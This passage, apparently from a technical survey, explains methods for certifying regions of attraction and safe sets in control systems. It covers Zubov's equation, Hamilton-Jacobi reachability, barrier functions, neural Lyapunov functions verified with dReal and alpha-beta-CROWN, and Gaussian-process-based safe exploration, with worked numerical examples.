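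Since J_C(x) = C(x) + J_C(f(x)), W satisfies

1 − W(x) = exp(−C(x)) · (1 − W(f(x))),

a form of the discrete-time Zubov equation in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025). In continuous time, it becomes the partial differential equation

Ẇ(x) = −C(x)(1 − W(x)).

The user supplies the dynamics and a cost, and the output is a function W whose level set W < 1 is the whole region of attraction. Liu and colleagues solve the equation by hand for ẋ = −x + x³, which the one-dimensional system approximates with a time step of 0.1. With C = 2x², the solution between −1 and 1 is W = x². The V in the example was therefore ideal, which is why the level-set search found the exact region.

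The cost C must shrink fast enough near the origin for the total cost to be finite. For example, the system ẋ = −x³ converges to the origin from every state, but ever more slowly. With C = x², its total cost is infinite from every state except zero, so estimating the region of attraction from W would wrongly give a single point. With C = |x|^2.5, the total cost is finite.

Few systems have a closed-form solution, and numerical solutions contain errors. In *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026) object that methods that solve such equations on a grid need a lot of computation, work only in low dimensions and give no formal guarantee, because nobody has bounded the discretisation error. An approximate W is still a good candidate for the level-set search. Liu and colleagues represented W with a neural network and then verified it.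 They certified 96 per cent of the region for the mild oscillator and 85 per cent for the stiff one, where the highest level they could verify was 0.64 instead of nearly 1. The method also handled a network of oscillators with 20 state variables, but this took about eight hours of training and 13 hours of verification on a laptop.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the states from which the best possible controller could keep the system out of a forbidden set, even under the worst disturbance within given limits. It also returns that controller, so none has to be supplied in advance. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of two aircraft that have to stay five miles apart. The forbidden set is every state in which they are closer than that, and the second aircraft is treated as the disturbance.

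Let l(x) be the distance from x to the nearest forbidden state, with a minus sign if x is itself inside the forbidden set. In discrete time, the method starts with m₀(x) = l(x) and repeats

m_{k+1}(x) = min( l(x), max over u of min over w of m_k(f(x, u, w)) ),

where w is the disturbance. The number m_k(x) is the largest clearance that the controller can guarantee over the next k steps. If it is zero or negative, the disturbance can force the system into the forbidden set within k steps, whatever the controller does. These states form the backward reachable tube. The word "tube" signals that the system may reach the set at any time up to k. A backward reachable set contains only the states from which it can be there at exactly the final time, which is not enough for safety. In continuous time, the repetition becomes a partial differential equation, which a computer solves backwards on a grid.

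To find states that can converge, the user reverses the roles, so that the controller tries to steer the system into the target, a small set around the equilibrium that a Lyapunov function has already certified. *Computation of Regions of Attraction for Hybrid Limit Cycles Using Reachability* (2022) takes this approach for walking robots, which settle into a repeating gait instead of a resting point. For the inverted pendulum with a torque limit of 0.225, at small angles and without friction, the tube would grow towards the strip −0.225 < θ + θ̇ < 0.225, where a controller can still stop the fall. To compute the region of attraction of a particular controller, the user replaces the choice of u in the formula with that controller's action.

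This generality requires a lot of computation, because the grid grows as fast as the table of states in the linear program for a CMDP. At 100 points per variable, six state variables need a trillion points. In 2015, Chen and Tomlin, in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the practical limit at about five state variables. Splitting a system into smaller parts can raise this limit. Bansal and colleagues report exact results for a quadrotor with six state variables, and for one near hovering with ten, but not every system splits in this way. For the standard grid method, *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still reports exponential growth in computation with the number of state variables.

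### Convergence through a forbidden state

The Lyapunov conditions do not require the system to avoid hazards. Suppose the states from 0.6 to 0.7 are forbidden in the one-dimensional example. From 0.8, the system moves to 0.771, 0.740, 0.706 and then 0.671, which is forbidden, even though V falls at every step and the state is converging to zero.

A level set certifies safety as well as convergence only if it also lies entirely inside the allowed states. The search must therefore also keep the level below the lowest value of V at any forbidden state. Here that value is 0.36, so the certified interval shrinks from (−1, 1) to (−0.6, 0.6). The true set of safe starting states is larger, (−1, 0.6), because trajectories that start between −1 and 0 converge from below and never come near the hazard. V = x² misses part of this set because it has the same value at x and −x. Serry and colleagues likewise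 criticize fixed forms of V in general because they cannot adapt to the shape of the constraints.

Zubov's method can avoid this by making the cost infinite at forbidden states. The total cost is then finite only from states that converge without entering a forbidden state, and W < 1 holds exactly at these safe starting states. Serry and colleagues extend this to systems with bounded disturbances. A system under continual disturbance may never settle at a point, so they require convergence to an invariant set under every disturbance within the bounds.

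### Barrier functions

Sometimes a machine only has to avoid harm, and convergence is beside the point. A delivery robot may drive anywhere in a building as long as it does not hit anyone. For this, control engineers use a barrier function h, which is at least zero in the safe set and negative outside it. Its condition in continuous time is

ḣ ≥ −a·h

for some a > 0, or more generally with any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0. Deep inside the set, where h is large, the system may head for the boundary. The closer it gets, the more slowly it may approach, and at the boundary, where h = 0, it may not move outwards at all. A set with such a function is therefore invariant. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) states the result for controllers: any sufficiently smooth controller that meets the condition throughout the set keeps the system in it.

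For the inverted pendulum, let z = θ + θ̇, so that ż = z + u. The strip is the set where h = 0.225² − z² is positive. With a = 1, the condition allows the motor to push the rod outwards with a torque of up to 0.10 at z = 0.1. At z = 0.2, the motor has to push back with at least 0.17, and at the edge it needs its full torque of 0.225. A controller that obeys these limits will never let the rod fall, but it need not bring the rod upright. It could hold the rod at a lean of 10 degrees forever with a constant torque of 0.175.

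A Lyapunov function V with a valid level c makes every smaller level set invariant as well, so the system can never move to a higher value of V. As *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) explains, a barrier function makes only the safe set invariant, and it does not have to be zero at one point and positive elsewhere. Any Lyapunov function with a valid level c therefore provides a barrier function, h = c − V, but the converse does not generally hold.

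A barrier function h is valid only if every state in its set has an allowed action that satisfies the barrier condition, so excluding the forbidden states is not enough. For example, a designer who wants to keep the lean below 30 degrees might try h = 30² − θ², with θ in degrees. But from rest at 20 degrees, the motor is already too weak to stop the fall, and no allowed torque will satisfy the condition for long. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest set that any barrier function could certify, which *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) calls the largest safe control invariant set.

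If the control u enters the dynamics linearly, as the motor's torque does, the barrier condition and the requirement that a Lyapunov function decrease are both linear inequalities in u. A controller can then find the smallest u that satisfies both by solving a quadratic program at each moment. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) analyses this combination. The two inequalities can conflict. If a system moves continuously along a line and the band between 0.6 and 0.7 is forbidden, no controller can bring the state safely from 0.8 to the equilibrium at zero. Designers usually enforce the barrier condition strictly and let the Lyapunov condition fail at a penalty, so the system stops short of the band and never reaches the equilibrium.

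## Neural Lyapunov functions and their verification

The level sets of a quadratic Lyapunov function are ellipsoids, and few regions of attraction have that shape. A neural network can represent functions with far more flexible level sets. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos compared three candidate Lyapunov functions on the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator: a standard quadratic, a quadratic optimised to certify as large a region as possible, and a function built from a network with 512 neurons. The two quadratics certified about the same region, and the network-based function certified a larger one, close to the true region of attraction.

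This flexibility makes the proof harder, because sum-of-squares programming does not apply to most networks.

### Why training is not a proof

Training adjusts the network at a finite number of sampled states, whereas V has to fall at every state in the region. Take ẋ = −x + x³, the continuous-time version of the earlier one-dimensional example, whose region of attraction is the interval (−1, 1). Suppose training has produced

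V(x) = x² + 0.02 sin²(10πx),

and the designer checks it at every multiple of 0.1. At these points the sine term and its slope are both zero, so V passes the test exactly as x² would. Between them, V has ripples. At x = 0.175 its slope is −0.28, so V rises as the state moves towards zero. This system converges anyway, but a gap between samples could also hide a second equilibrium in which the system gets stuck.

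Long and Bayoumi modelled Lyapunov functions with small networks in 1993. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018), Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause designed a network that is positive everywhere except at the origin, whatever its weights. They covered the gaps between samples with Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast a function can change. According to Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, the resulting stability conditions are conservative. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a Lyapunov function and the controller together and used a solver to find states that violated the Lyapunov conditions. In 2024, Yang, Dai and colleagues extended neural Lyapunov methods to output feedback, where the controller receives sensor readings instead of the full state.

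### The training loop

Most later work alternates between training and looking for violations. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) describe a complete version in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*:

1. Rescale the state variables to run from −1 to 1, and train V to resemble a simple quadratic.
2. Train V and the controller together to reduce violations on the sampled states.
3. Keep both networks fixed and search for a counterexample, a state where V violates a condition. The search starts from many states and moves each one in small steps in the direction that increases the violation.
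4. Add the counterexamples to the samples and return to step 2.
5. When the search finds nothing, run a verifier. If it reports a violation, add states near it to the samples and return to step 2. If it proves that there is none, stop.

The quantity that step 2 reduces is a weighted sum of the averages of

max(0, ε|x|² − V(x)) and max(0, V̇(x) + ε|x|²)

over the samples. Both are zero once V is at least ε|x|² and falls at a rate of at least ε|x|² at every sample. A large margin ε forces the controller to act aggressively, and a very small one makes verification difficult.

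Hu and colleagues build some conditions into the networks, so that they hold without training. They subtract each network's value at the origin from its output, which makes V and the control input exactly zero there. They also pass the controller's output through a function that stays between −1 and 1 and multiply the result by the actuator's limit, so the controller cannot exceed that limit.

The loop of training and searching for counterexamples may never finish. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that without a good starting point, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can eliminate them.

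A successful check proves only that V decreases within the box of states the verifier examined. The certified region must therefore be a sublevel set of V that lies entirely inside this box. If the set reached the edge, the system could leave the box there and enter states where V has not been checked.

### Interval bounds and linear bounds

dReal, the solver that Hu and colleagues use, is a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas. The designer asks it for a state in the box at which V does not fall. If there is none, V falls everywhere in the box.

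dReal calculates an interval that is certain to contain every value of V̇ in the box. If the whole interval is negative, the box passes. Otherwise dReal splits the box and tests the parts. When a part that has not passed becomes smaller than a tolerance δ, dReal reports it as a violation. Such a report can be a false alarm, but an answer that no violation exists is a proof.

For ẋ = −x + x³ with V = x², V̇ = −2x² + 2x⁴. When x is between 0.5 and 0.8, V̇ actually lies between −0.5 and −0.375. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, the first between −1.28 and −0.5 and the second between 0.125 and 0.82, so its bounds on the sum are −1.16 and 0.32. Because the upper bound is positive, this check can't verify that V̇ is negative on the interval. Splitting the interval at 0.65 gives upper bounds of −0.14 and −0.03, which verifies both halves.

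The interval is so wide because the calculation ignores the fact that x has the same value in both terms. Linear bound propagation takes this into account by replacing each term with a straight line that lies above it. On the same box,

−2x² ≤ −2.6x + 0.845 and 2x⁴ ≤ 2.314x − 1.032.

The sum of the two lines is −0.286x − 0.187, which is at most −0.33, so the box passes without a split.

In the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain how to use this method for control problems. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, breaks the Lyapunov condition down into elementary operations, including those of the controller, the dynamics and V. It bounds each operation with straight lines and combines them into one linear bound for the whole condition. If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier uses branch-and-bound, splitting the box of states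 into smaller boxes on which the lines fit better. A graphics processor can test tens of thousands of boxes at once, but satisfiability solvers generally cannot exploit this parallelism.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of boxes the verifier has to test. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) gets them from limits on the second and higher derivatives of the condition. Each box takes slightly longer to test, but the verifier can discard much larger parts of the state space at once. In the worst case, the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for a grid.

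### The gap around the equilibrium

V̇ is exactly zero at the equilibrium, so no box that contains it can pass a test that V̇ is strictly negative. In the boxes around it, V̇ is negative but tiny, so even a slightly loose bound includes zero. Verifiers therefore exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which the designer must handle separately.

The two-stage method of Li and colleagues excludes a small level set from verification and proves only that the system reaches that set. Their network makes the exclusion necessary because its lowest point may not be exactly at the equilibrium, in which case V rises somewhere nearby. They consider this guarantee enough for most practical purposes if the excluded set is small.

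To prove convergence to the equilibrium itself, Hu and colleagues use a second, quadratic Lyapunov function inside an excluded ball of radius σ. Its rate of change is at most

−(q − K|x|)|x|²,

where q measures how fast the linear part of the dynamics reduces the quadratic, and K limits the effect of the nonlinear part. The quadratic therefore falls wherever |x| is below q/K. The excluded ball also has to fit inside a level set of the quadratic within that distance, which makes the largest allowed σ somewhat smaller than q/K. For a Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, Hu and colleagues used a σ of 0.1, and the limit was 0.83. For a magnet that holds an iron ball in the air, they used 0.04, and the limit was 0.062.

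Bechihi and Kapnopoulos define V as the sum of a squared network output and a quadratic, so they need no second function. They choose the quadratic so that, near the origin, V behaves like a Lyapunov function of the linearised system. They then calculate the radius of a ball in which V is guaranteed to decrease, and use dReal to check the rest of the region.

Serry and colleagues first certify a small ellipsoid with a quadratic function and enlarge it as far as they can verify. The network's output then only has to decrease along trajectories in a band around the ellipsoid, provided that the band's inner edge lies inside it. Its errors near the equilibrium therefore do not invalidate the certificate.

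The enlargement step can make the certified region much larger. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025) use a similar construction for systems with random noise in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*. In their example with two state variables, a bound on the nonlinear terms certified the quadratic function up to level 0.33. Checking the decrease condition directly raised the level to 2.3, giving an ellipse with about seven times the area.

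### Training on Zubov's equation

Training also needs a mixture of states from inside and outside the current region. The region may collapse towards the equilibrium if all the samples come from outside it, and nothing makes it grow if they all come from inside. Random sampling rarely gives a good mixture. For a pole balanced on a cart, the region that the two-stage method eventually found filled less than 1 per cent of the training box, so nearly all random samples would have fallen outside it.

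Zubov's function W is below 1 inside the region of attraction and equal to 1 outside, so it identifies the region. Li and colleagues train a network to satisfy Zubov's equation and use the network's current output to choose the next samples. They draw one batch from states where the output is clearly below 1 and another from states where it is as close to 1 as possible.

The training box grows with the region. At regular intervals, the algorithm simulates trajectories from inside the current region and extends the box to the farthest states that the converging trajectories reach. Fixing the box in advance might make the region too small.

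The network also needs target values for W, which depend on the total cost until the system converges. Because simulating every motion to the end would take a long time, the algorithm simulates only a short stretch, sometimes just 0.01 seconds, and uses the network's own estimate for the rest of the cost, much as reinforcement learning does with a value function. A second stage then removes the remaining counterexamples.

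Li and colleagues report certified regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. Such ratios depend heavily on the number of state variables. With six variables, a region 7.3 times as wide in every direction has 150,000 times the volume, while with two variables it would have to be almost 390 times as wide. The method trains the controller as well as V, so the comparison does not separate the effects of a better certificate and a better controller.

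### Disturbances and forbidden states

Serry and colleagues certify regions for systems with a disturbance w that can take any value in a known set at every step. The verifier treats w as an additional input and has to prove that

V(f(x, w)) ≤ V(x) − ε

for every state x in the band and every allowed w. It also checks that x is not a forbidden state and that the next state is still in the box. Since V falls by at least ε at each step, the system crosses a band between the levels c₁ and c₂ in at most about (c₂ − c₁)/ε steps, whatever the disturbance does.

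The network learns from simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 random disturbance sequences for each sampled state. These sequences may miss the most harmful one, but that cannot produce a false certificate, because the verifier accounts for all disturbances.

In three of their examples, Serry and colleagues also trained networks without the disturbance. These networks certified larger regions when verification also left out the disturbance. When verification included it, they failed in two of the three examples, a small power system with uncertain damping and a rod with an uncertain pivot position. The networks trained with the disturbance passed in all three and certified the largest regions. The ellipsoids also passed in all three but certified smaller regions, so a simple V can be the more robust choice if the designer does not know the disturbance during training.

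### Random noise and supermartingales

No worst-case guarantee is possible with Gaussian noise, so Su and colleagues certify a minimum probability that the system stays in a level set and converges. The noise in their model depends on the state and vanishes at the equilibrium, since otherwise the system could never settle there.

Noise changes the condition on V. For one state variable and noise of strength s(x), the expected rate of change of V is

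V′(x)f(x) + ½ s(x)² V″(x).

The second term accounts for the curvature of V. If V curves upwards, a random step away from the equilibrium raises V by more than an equal step towards it lowers V. When the whole expression is zero or negative throughout the level set, V is a supermartingale there, meaning that its expected future value is never higher than its present value.

This limits the probability of leaving the level set. Suppose the system starts at x₀, and stop the clock if V ever reaches the level c. The expected value of V is then still at most V(x₀). But V equals c in every run that leaves the set and is at least zero in all the others, so c times the probability of leaving is at most V(x₀). Hence

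Pr(the system never leaves) ≥ 1 − V(x₀)/c.

If the expected rate of change is strictly negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, the runs that stay in the set also converge, with probability 1.

For the one-dimensional system with noise of strength 0.5x and V = x², the expected rate of change of V is x²(2x² − 1.75). This is negative when |x| is below 0.94, except at the equilibrium, so c can be almost 0.875. From x₀ = 0.3, the system converges with a probability of at least 1 − 0.09/0.875, or about 90 per cent. For a guarantee of 99 per cent, it has to start within about 0.094 of the equilibrium, a tenth of the distance to the edge of the region.

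Changing V to x⁴ shrinks the region to |x| < 0.79, but it raises the guarantee at |x| = 0.3 to 98 per cent and gives a guarantee of at least 99 per cent for |x| up to 0.25. The V with the largest level set is therefore not necessarily best for a designer who needs a high probability.

Su and colleagues aim for the largest set, and train V on a version of Zubov's equation whose solution is below 1 wherever the system has any chance of converging. On a noisy Van der Pol oscillator, they certified a larger level set with their network than with either a quadratic or a sum-of-squares function. However, the guaranteed probability of convergence falls to zero at the edge of this set. They also found that noise can help the oscillator converge. More than 10 per cent of 10,000 simulated runs with noise converged from a state at which the oscillator would not converge without it.

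### Dimensions and run times

Most of the certificates are for small systems.

| Work | State variables | Verifier | Certified region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | several systems, including one with 4 | α,β-CROWN | 5 to 150,000 times the volume of earlier ones |
| Bechihi and Kapnopoulos | 2 | dReal | larger than with quadratics |
| Su and colleagues | 2 | dReal | larger than with sum-of-squares |
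| Serry and colleagues | 2 and 3 | α,β-CROWN | larger than ellipsoids under disturbance |
| Hu and colleagues | 3 | dReal | no comparison by size |

Liu and colleagues took 13 hours to verify a much larger system than these, a network of oscillators with 20 state variables, but the network consists of many similar parts.

α,β-CROWN has reduced the time considerably. Li and colleagues found it 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal on the systems they could verify. A check that takes one minute with α,β-CROWN would, at those ratios, take dReal between 40 minutes and a week. For the rod with three state variables, Serry and colleagues needed about 14 times as long to train the network as to verify it, although they trained on a laptop and verified on a powerful data-centre processor. Including the disturbance made verification 1.1 to 2.5 times as long. Su and colleagues still expect both verification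 and the generation of training data to be difficult in high dimensions.

A certified region may also be small compared with the motions of interest. Hu and colleagues certified the Lorenz system only in a box from −1 to 1 in each variable, whereas its uncontrolled chaotic motion spans tens of units.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to the equations the designer gave the verifier. Hu and colleagues estimated these equations from measurements, assuming they already knew which functions could appear in the dynamics. For noisy measurements, they required V to decrease for every model consistent with the data and an assumed limit on the noise. If that limit is too low, the true system may not be among these models.

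The equations may also simplify time by dividing it into steps. Serry and colleagues model the power system in steps of 0.2 time units and require the state to avoid two forbidden discs. At a speed of 0.5, the angle changes by 0.1 in one step, so the real system could cut across the edge of a disc between two allowed states. The disturbance set also limits what a certificate covers. The certificate for the rod allows the pivot to be off by up to 4 per cent of the rod's length, but does not cover an error of 5 per cent.

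Numerical tolerances can weaken the claim too. An example in the tutorial by Li and colleagues asks the verifier to prove that

V(x_next) − V(x) + 0.1V(x) < 10⁻⁶.

This guarantees a decrease only while V is at least 10⁻⁵, so a system that satisfies it may come close to the equilibrium without converging to it.

Rounding also introduces error. In single precision, which is common on graphics processors, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. Unless the verifier accounts for rounding, a calculated upper bound of −10⁻⁸ does not prove the true value is negative. Requiring V to fall by a margin ε, as Serry and colleagues do, protects against this if ε is well above the rounding error.

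Finally, the steps of the argument outside the verifier must also be proved. Hu and colleagues obtain K, the bound on the nonlinear part near the equilibrium, from the largest curvature they found at many sampled states in the excluded ball. The true maximum could be higher, and a trajectory that starts in the ball may briefly leave it before converging, so the bound should also hold in a slightly larger ball. The Lorenz result would still hold if the true K were eight times the sampled value, but the certificate for the levitated ball would fail if it were more than 1.5 times the sampled value.

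## Learning a region of attraction safely on an unknown system

The certificates in the last two sections are valid only if the designer's equations are accurate. If a pendulum is heavier than in the equations, the certified region may include states from which it falls. Measurements can correct the equations, but they have to come from the real machine. Hu and colleagues use data recorded beforehand and do not address how to record it safely.

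In a 2016 paper, Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues addressed this problem for a fixed controller. They started from a small region known to be safe, took measurements only inside it, and enlarged the region as the data came in. In a 2017 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the method to improve the controller as well.

### Gaussian-process confidence bounds

Both papers model the true dynamics as f = f₀ + g, where f₀ is a known prior model, for instance from physics, and g is its unknown error. A Gaussian process estimates g from measurements.

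It starts from a kernel k(x, x′), a function that sets how strongly the values of g at two states are correlated. After n measurements, collected in a vector y, the prediction at x and its variance are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y,
σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(x),

where the vector k(x) holds the kernel values between x and the measured states, the matrix K holds those among the measured states, and s² is the variance of the measurement noise. Take the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/0.5), a noise variance of 0.01 and a single measurement. The standard deviation σ falls from 1 to 0.1 at the measured state and to 0.80 at a distance of 0.5. At a distance of 1.5 it is still practically 1, so the measurement has no effect there.

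A safety proof needs error bars that hold at all states together. The bound has the form

|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for every x and every n, with probability at least 1 − δ.

To calculate the confidence scale β, the designer must assume that g is not too irregular. The theory considers functions built from kernel bumps, g(x) = Σ αᵢk(x, xᵢ), and measures their size by

‖g‖² = Σ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ),

with the sum over all pairs i and j. This is the RKHS norm, named after the reproducing kernel Hilbert space to which such functions belong. A bound ‖g‖ ≤ B limits how fast g can change. With B = 1 and the kernel above, g can change by at most 0.2 over a distance of 0.1.

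In the 2017 paper, the scale is

β = B + 4s√(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where γₙ, the information capacity, is the most that n measurements could reveal about g. For common kernels γₙ grows more slowly than n, so measurements can still shrink the error bars even though β rises. The probability 1 − δ refers to the measurement noise and not to g. As *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out, an adversary could choose the unknown function and the bound would still hold, provided that the norm is at most B.

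### Certifying a fixed controller

The 2016 method works in continuous time. The designer supplies a controller, a Lyapunov function V and an initial safe set on which V is known to decrease under the true dynamics. The origin must be an equilibrium of both the prior model and the true system.

With one state variable, V changes at the rate V′(x)(f₀(x) + g(x)). Since this is linear in g, the Gaussian process for g also gives a prediction of the rate, V′(x)(f₀(x) + μ(x)), with standard deviation |V′(x)|σ(x). The algorithm then repeats four steps:

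1. At every point of a grid, add β standard deviations to the predicted rate. This gives an upper bound on the true rate.
2. Find the largest level c for which the upper bound is below −Lτ at every grid point in the level set. Here τ is the grid spacing and L limits how fast the rate can change from one state to the next.
3. Among the states in this level set and the initial safe set, choose the one where σ is largest, and measure the dynamics there.
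4. Update the Gaussian process and return to step 1.

The estimate can be too small because σ is large or because the margin Lτ is large. More measurements reduce σ and a finer grid reduces Lτ, but neither can make up for the other or for a poor V.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified set lies inside the true region of attraction. For a variant that enlarges the set more slowly, they prove that a finite number of measurements is enough to find, up to a chosen accuracy, the largest level set the method could certify.

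### A prior model that certified unsafe states

The test system was a simulated inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a motor too weak to recover it from beyond 30 degrees. The prior model was linear, ignored friction and assumed a mass of 0.10 kg. The controller was the optimal linear controller for this model, and V was its quadratic cost. The initial safe set contained angles up to 5 degrees and speeds up to 10 degrees per second.

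The region certified using the prior model alone was larger than the true region of attraction, so it included some unsafe states. The linear model's lower pendulum mass helps to explain this error. A motor that can just hold the real pendulum at 30 degrees could hold the lighter one at up to 43 degrees.

After 100 measurements, the learned region lay inside the true one but was clearly smaller. Berkenkamp and colleagues attribute the difference to the margin Lτ and say that a finer grid would enlarge the region. The pendulum example shows two errors that a designer has to weigh, since the uncorrected model gave a wrong estimate with high confidence and the learned model left out safe states.

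### Assumptions for improving the controller

A fixed controller limits how far the region can grow. The 2017 method therefore also changes the controller, now in discrete time with x_next = f₀(x, u) + g(x, u). Its safety proof needs the following:

- **Continuity.** f₀, g and the controller are Lipschitz continuous, with known limits on how fast they can change. Certain neural networks qualify as controllers.
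- **Calibrated error bars.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's error is at most βσ at every state and action and after every measurement. Any statistical model with this property will do.
- **A Lyapunov function.** The designer supplies V, and its gradient is zero only at the origin, which keeps the level sets in one piece.
- **An initial controller.** It stabilises the system in a small set around the origin. The designer can usually build it from the prior model, because most models are accurate near the equilibrium and get worse further away.

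The theory of exploration also assumes that the norm of g is at most B and that the agent can bring the system to any state it chooses to measure. Throughout, the agent observes the full state. Noise may affect its measurements but not the system's motion.

### The check on a grid

Let U(x, u) be the upper bound on V at the next state. If V changes by at most L_V per unit of distance, then

U(x, u) = V(μ(x, u)) + L_V βσ(x, u),

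where μ now stands for the predicted next state. The algorithm also keeps the lowest bound found so far, so new data can never raise U. At every grid point in the level set, it checks that

U(x, π(x)) < V(x) − Lτ.

Here τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, so with one state variable the points are 2τ apart. The margin Lτ covers the states between them. Moving by τ from a grid point changes V(x) by at most L_V τ. The controller's action changes by at most L_π τ, so state and action together change by (1 + L_π)τ. The next state then changes by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and V at the next state by L_V times that. Adding the two effects gives

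L = L_V L_f(1 + L_π) + L_V.

The one-dimensional system x_next = 0.9x + 0.1x³ has the exact region of attraction (−1, 1). With V = x², the steepest slopes on this interval are L_V = 2 for V and L_f = 1.2 for the dynamics. The controller is already part of the equation, so L_π = 0 and L = 4.4. With τ = 0.005, the grid points are 0.01 apart and the margin is Lτ = 0.022.

V has to fall by more than this margin, and its fall in one step is

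0.19x² − 0.18x⁴ − 0.01x⁶.

If the model is exact, the grid points with |x| from 0.37 to 0.93 pass. If the mean prediction is right but has a standard deviation of 0.0015, then with β = 2 the next state is known to within 0.003 and V to within 0.006. V then has to fall by more than 0.028, which it does only for |x| between about 0.42 and 0.91. The strip next to the boundary, between 0.91 and 1, is lost because the grid is coarse and the model is imperfect.

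The largest decrease in V in this system is 0.049, at |x| = 0.71. If τ is above 0.011, no state would pass even with a perfect model. A designer who gets an empty region should therefore calculate the margin before collecting more data.

The paper's theorem requires checking only the grid points inside the level set. A state just inside the edge can have its nearest grid point just outside, so a designer should check those outside points too. In the example, stopping at 0.91 avoids the problem.

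### Why the method needs an initial safe set

The check fails near the origin even though the system converges from there. V falls by only about 0.19x² per step there, while the margin is constant. Within 0.148 of the origin, V is below 0.022, so a state could pass only if V became negative, which is impossible.

The initial safe set has to fill this gap, so in the example it must contain every state with |x| up to about 0.42. V is assumed to decrease inside this set, and the check shows that it decreases in the rest of the interval from −0.91 to 0.91. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore count the initial set as having passed the check from the start. Neural verification leaves out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium for the same reason.

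If the designer is sure only of a smaller initial set, the grid must be finer. A set that reaches 0.2 requires a τ of about 0.0016 or less, even with a perfect model. The gap shrinks only with the square root of τ, so a grid ten times as fine reduces it from 0.37 to 0.11.

Calculating the slope of V separately in each part of the state space helps more. V = x² is almost flat near the origin, so using local slopes shrinks the gap to about 0.1 on the same grid. Berkenkamp and colleagues also used local slopes in their experiment, and report that this greatly speeds up exploration without affecting the guarantee.

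### Safe experiments and the backup policy

To improve its model, the agent has to try actions other than the controller's. An action u in a certified state x is safe to try if

U(x, u) ≤ c,

because the next state is then still in the certified region and the controller can take over. V may rise during the experiment, as long as it does not rise above c.

Suppose the agent can push the one-dimensional system by u, so that x_next = 0.9x + 0.1x³ + u. The certified region extends to 0.91, which gives c = 0.828, and the uncertainty in V is again 0.006. At x = 0.5, the agent may push outwards by up to 0.44. At x = 0.8, it may push by up to 0.13, which would move the system to 0.90. At the edge of the region, it may push by only 0.012.

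The current controller serves as the backup policy. If U is above c for an exploratory action, the agent takes the controller's action instead. Earlier methods also used backup policies, but assumed that someone had provided one that was safe everywhere. Here the backup policy needs to be safe only in the certified region, and it improves with the data.

One round of the practical algorithm runs as follows:

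1. Improve the controller by gradient descent on its expected long-term cost, with a penalty where U is high compared with V.
2. Keep the new controller fixed and find the largest level c that passes the grid check.
3. Find the states and actions that are safe to try.
4. Choose the pair where the next value of V is most uncertain, and use the backup policy to bring the system there.
5. Measure the next state and update the Gaussian process.

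Safety comes from step 2, which checks whatever controller the training has produced, since the penalty in step 1 does not guarantee anything. If the new region is smaller than the old one, the agent can go back to the previous controller, whose certificate still holds.

### What the theorems promise

Theorem 2 states that if the grid check succeeds, then with probability at least 1 − δ, V falls at every state in the level set, and the level set is therefore part of the region of attraction. Theorem 3 extends this guarantee to the whole of training, so with the same probability the certified set lies inside the true region after every round, even though the controller keeps changing. The failure probability does not accumulate over rounds because they all rely on the same error bars.

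Theorem 4 covers exploration by an idealised algorithm that chooses from a finite set of actions and uses the Lipschitz constants to enlarge its safe set slowly. With probability at least 1 − δ, no measurement takes the system out of the region of attraction, and after a finite number n* of measurements the agent has found at least as many safe state-action pairs as an oracle would. The oracle starts from the same initial set and knows the next value of V to within ε wherever it can safely measure. It is limited to the same V, grid and class of controllers, so the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will find the full region of attraction.

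The number n* can be enormous. According to the proof, it has to satisfy

n*/(β²γₙ) ≥ C q L_V²(N + 1)/ε²,

with β and γₙ taken at n = n*, where q is the number of state variables, N is the number of pairs that the oracle could reach with perfect knowledge, and C = 8/ln(1 + 1/s²). (The theorem as printed divides by L_V² instead of multiplying by it.) Take the one-dimensional system with 200 grid points, 20 possible actions, noise of 0.001 and ε = 0.006. The right-hand side is then about 260 million. The theorem shows that safe exploration is possible in principle, but nobody could plan an experiment with it.

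The practical algorithm keeps the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee. Finding the controller with the largest certified region is intractable, so the algorithm uses gradient steps instead, and these may get stuck.

### Fifty measurements on a simulated pendulum

The 2017 experiment also used an inverted pendulum with limited torque. The prior model was again linear, with too low a mass and no friction. The initial controller was optimal for this model, so it pushed too weakly and was safe only in a small region. The new controller was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and V was its expected discounted cost. Such a cost is not necessarily a Lyapunov function, but the grid check would have revealed any failure of V to decrease.

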